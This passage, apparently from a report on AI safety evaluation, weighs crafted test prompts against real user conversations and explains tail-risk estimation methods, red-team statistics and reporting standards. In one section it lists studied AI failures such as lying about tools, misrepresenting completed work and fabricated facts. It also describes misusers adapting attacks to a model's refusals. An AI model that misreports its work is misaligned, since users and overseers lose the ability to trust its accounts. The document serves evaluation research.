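In real use, failures involving crisis resources, stereotypes and political bias occurred in far fewer than 1% of conversations or replies. The rates are low largely because these subjects seldom come up, so they don't show that models behave better with real users than with testers. OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations are less affected by this problem because they compare two versions of a model on the same kind of traffic. Even so, the hard cases overstated the improvement in two of three areas.

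The evidence that model rankings change between crafted prompts and real conversations is weaker. Abstract tests of gender bias failed to identify the model that was least biased on realistic tasks, but those tasks were also crafted. The two versions of GPT-5 ranked in the same order on hard cases and in real traffic. None of these studies ranked a larger group of models on both crafted and real prompts, so Ash's lead over the general models has been shown only on 30 prompts.

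**Kinds of failure.** Using real conversations most clearly affected which failures researchers found. The logs already included a user who wrote about self-harm in coloured shapes and another who had a chatbot script an entire courtship, so researchers did not have to imagine these cases. Changing what counts as a failure can also reveal a lot. Researchers found the moralising refusals and the contradictory security advice by looking beyond whether a single reply was acceptable, which they could also have done with crafted prompts.

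## What only crafted tests can show

Real conversations can reveal a failure only if users have already created the situation that causes it, often enough for a sample to include it. Developers also have to worry about disasters too rare to appear in any sample, attackers who change tactics after each refusal, and tasks that no earlier model could attempt. Crafted prompts are still the main source of evidence about these before a release.

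### Rare disasters

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, yet a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily. That rate hardly matters for an error like a wrong battle date, but it is a serious problem if the model is giving out working instructions for a biological weapon.

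A test writer can ask about a dangerous subject directly, and researchers have tried two ways of estimating how often the model would fail on it. They use skewed sampling when the model very rarely gives a bad reply to a given prompt, and extrapolation when the dangerous prompt itself is rare.

#### Skewed sampling

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the chance that a model will answer one fixed request harmfully. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample *k* replies from that version, and reduce the weight of each harmful reply to correct for the alteration:

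$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\text{harmful replies}} \frac{\Pr(\text{original model writes this reply})}{\Pr(\text{unsafe version writes this reply})}$$

Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 100 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, an evaluator would expect only one harmful reply in 10,000, far too few to estimate the rate reliably.

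On 313 harmful requests and five small open models, the method generally matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But the comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary replies per request. If the true rate of harmful replies is one in 10,000, a sample of that size can easily contain none, or two. They also excluded requests for which the sample contained no harmful replies.

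Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely reply. With ordinary sampling alone, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 attempts. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate for its most likely reply but a rate of 63.9% over 10,000 attempts, so a test with one reply per prompt would have missed this difference between the two models.

The wording of a request can matter even more than the number of attempts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate was about one in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst of the 25 alternatives. An evaluator can therefore measure the rate for one crafted wording precisely and still know little about the rate when people phrase the request differently. Applying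 the method to real users' messages would help, and Angell and colleagues suggest something similar, but outsiders can't do this with most commercial models because it requires access to the model's weights.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated much lower rates, down to one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of their repeated estimates with the small model GPT-2 were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, on average. To know the true rates, they had to choose simple events, such as a reply containing particular pieces of text. Nobody has shown the same accuracy for something as hard to define as dangerous advice.

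#### Extrapolation

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with the probability *p* that each test prompt produces the bad behaviour, even if it didn't do so in the test. They convert *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which is higher for more dangerous prompts. If *S* is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then among the highest scores

$$\log S \approx a\psi + b$$

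which is a straight line. They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to *S* = 1/*n*, which gives a forecast for the most dangerous of *n* prompts.

When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of test sizes, they report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten and that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is dangerous because it understates the risk.

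These conditions were favourable, because a language model wrote all the prompts and the small test sets came from the same source as the large sets they were meant to predict. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among only 2,050 others by a factor of about 60.

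They explain that the line can fail when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt. Few samples of a thousand messages would include someone who writes about self-harm in coloured shapes, like the user in the Ash audit. A line fitted to everyone else's messages can't show how the model would treat that person. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst cases become easier to predict. Retraining cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but it has not yet been tried on a large commercial model.

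Another option is to extrapolate from a version of the model that fails more often. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), blended a model with a less safe variant in varying proportions, measured the failure rate where it was high, and extended the trend to the original model. This method identified which prompts the model would ever comply with, using up to 30 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling. They tested only one small model on 200 crafted prompts, and the trend may not hold for other models or prompts.

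For now, these methods can help a developer tell a risk of one in 10,000 from one in a billion, but they are much less useful for telling one in a million from one in 10 million. All of them depend on someone choosing suitable prompts first.

### Determined misusers

People who work hard to misuse a chatbot are a tiny share of its users. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary. The true number is presumably higher, since some such users will have escaped notice.

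A failure rate averaged over all users hides how a model responds to a small number of misusers. Suppose 1,000 misusers each send 100 messages in a month when the chatbot writes 10 billion replies. Their messages would be one in 100,000 of the total. If a new model helped with all of them and the old model with none, the overall failure rate would rise by only 0.001 percentage points, and a replay of 200,000 messages would contain about two of theirs. It may contain even fewer, because people with criminal plans have an obvious reason to opt out of data use, and OpenAI's sample excludes everyone who does.

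Misusers also adapt. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network that removed a well-known sign of AI writing from its text, apparently because people had begun to look for it. A logged attack records what somebody tried against an older model in response to its refusals, and the same person would try something else against a new model. The log may also be incomplete, because some misusers switch between companies' models during one operation, as OpenAI notes in a 2026 report with the same title.

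A skilled attacker working directly on the new model can supply much better evidence. Kaur gives an illustrative calculation. Suppose a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails against a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine:

$$\frac{1-0.9}{1-0.1} = \frac{1}{9}$$

If dangerous models fail on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones on one in 2,000, a fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide the same evidence.

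How much a clean result lowers the odds that a model is dangerous depends on how well the attacking team distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones. If the team also breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure to break a model reduces those odds by only a third. To interpret a clean result, a developer therefore has to try the same attackers on a model known to be dangerous and estimate how often they break an acceptable one. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build dangerous reference models but almost never report how often their attackers break them. An attacker's whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred messages, because each message depends on the reply to the last.

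Attack tests still miss whatever the testers don't think of. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 study never asked for malicious programs, yet about two-thirds of the 832 banned accounts used AI to make tools such as malware. Anthropic also found that the standard catalogue of hacking techniques omits some of the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous attackers, such as letting an AI run an attack without human direction. Testers who worked from that catalogue would not test for this behaviour.

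Investigators can correct this by searching logs for misuse instead of sampling them at random. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations in seven areas of harm, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse, and explains that the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Test writers can use such cases to decide which attacks to test next.

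### New abilities

In 2023, ChatGPT couldn't cancel a holiday, claim the refund and tell the rest of the family, so users didn't ask it to. Replaying conversations from that year therefore can't show whether a new model would cancel the wrong booking.

Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to forecast failures in real ChatGPT traffic. Their forecasting errors were about 37 times as large for six categories that seemed closely tied to tools and long tasks as for the other categories. The six were lying about tools, calculator hacking, fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, misrepresenting completed work and promising to work in the background.

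The 37-fold figure is hard to interpret. The smallest possible error is 1×, so errors 37 times as large would average at least 37×. Yet Sheahan and Carroll report an average error of only 3.6× across all eight kinds of misconduct, including these six. They must have averaged the two figures differently, and a few very large errors may account for much of the 37. A second measure, which allows for chance in small counts, also showed significantly worse forecasts for the six, so the finding that these forecasts were worse is more reliable than the 37-fold figure.

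More recent logs help, but only until models gain another new ability. Williams and colleagues warn that even skewed sampling would be insufficient if a new ability creates dangers that old prompts don't bring out. A test writer can prepare for the ability before anyone has used it, for example by giving the model a pretend travel account with two similar bookings. The writer has to guess what people will ask for, and some guesses will be wrong. If the crafted tests show that a limited release is safe, a few thousand users can then supply the first real requests.

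### The case against relying on crafted scores

A crafted test can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Yang and colleagues say this of searches for prompts that break a model, and Jones and colleagues add that such searches can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. A developer who fixes each newly found failure may spend months on problems that no user will meet, while more common problems continue, such as a chatbot giving thousands of people one-sided advice about their divorces.

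Scores on a fixed test can also improve while everyday conduct gets worse, or the reverse. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate on Challenging Prompts about sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, but the rate in real traffic rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the test failure rate for help with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

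Challenging Prompts come from real users, so this is only indirect evidence against crafted prompts. Replay missed the rise in sexual content too. Developers should therefore measure their models' real conduct after every release, whichever test they used beforehand.

The objection is strong for common, moderate harms, where frequency determines how many people suffer, but much weaker for catastrophic ones. If a model can give a determined person effective help with a weapon that could kill thousands, the developer has to fix it, even if no such person has yet appeared in the logs.

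### Which prompts to use for which decision

| Decision | Main source of prompts | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a new version | Replay of recent, representative conversations | Crafted tests of severe harms and new abilities, either of which can block the release |
| Which of several models to use | The same random sample of conversations for every model, from people like the intended users | Crafted prompts for rare harms that matter to those users |
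| Where to look for unknown failures | Real and replayed conversations, searched without a fixed list | Open-ended attacks, and trials of new features |
| Whether severe misuse is possible | Skilled attackers who adapt to the model | Cases from investigations of real misuse |
| Whether a developer's figures are right (outside audit) | A random sample that the auditor draws inside the developer's system | The auditor's own unpublished crafted prompts; WildChat if the developer refuses access |

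The decision to release a model shouldn't rest on a single score that averages results from crafted tests and real conversations. Good results on one don't make up for serious failures on the other, such as a successful attack that yields dangerous help or a sharp rise in bad advice in ordinary use. Auditors need unpublished prompts because developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on any test they have seen.

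#### What a report should state about its prompts

Readers can't interpret a failure rate without knowing:

- who wrote the prompts, for what purpose and under what instructions
- how the evaluators selected them, from which dates, and which users or conversations they left out
- whether the model had the product's usual instructions, tools and safeguards
- how often the model recognised the prompts as a test
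- how many prompts and replies there were, how many failed, and how people checked the judge

Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. The model answered each prompt five times, making 1,640 replies, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful replies. Readers can work out the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer, but not the share of replies that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

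A result of zero also needs an upper limit. If a model passes 520 independent prompts, its true failure rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174, at 95% confidence. Near-duplicates raise that limit. If a set consists of families of *m* similar prompts, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, the set is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

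independent prompts. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth only about 150.

A good statement can still be short. Here is an invented one:

> We drew 50,000 user messages at random from English conversations held in October, excluding users who had opted out and conversations with attachments. The new model wrote one reply to each, with the product's usual instructions and safeguards. The judge flagged 31 replies, and two reviewers confirmed 19 of them, or 38 per 100,000 (95% interval 23 to 59). The reviewers also read 2,000 random unflagged replies and found no failures. A sample of that size could miss a failure rate of up to 150 per 100,000, so the true total may be several times our estimate.
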